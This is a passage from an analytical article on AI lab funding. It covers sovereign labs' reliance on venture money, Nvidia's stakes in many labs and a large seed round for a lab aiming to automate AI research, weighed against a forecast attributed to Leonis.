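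State money doesn't fit as well, because Radical Ventures's examples, Mistral and Cohere, already sell models to businesses, which makes them strategic labs in Leonis's terms. Governments, like other investors, seem to prefer labs that already have a product. The 60 sovereign labs have raised about $57 billion, and if venture funds stopped funding them, states might not make up the difference. Half of those labs could close without Leonis having to call it a general collapse.

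The different kinds of backers are also less independent than the table suggests. Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 labs and in nine of Etzioni's 12. If demand for Nvidia's chips fell, the company would have less money to invest just as venture funds were becoming more cautious. Lower AI share prices would also make it harder for labs to raise money from anyone else.

By December, there was little sign that different kinds of investors were funding different kinds of research. Venture firms led a $1.2 billion seed round for Discovery Loop, which wants to automate AI research, work that Leonis ranks among the slowest and most expensive. If the forecast is right, over the next year or two such rounds should become rarer, or chip makers and governments should start to lead them.
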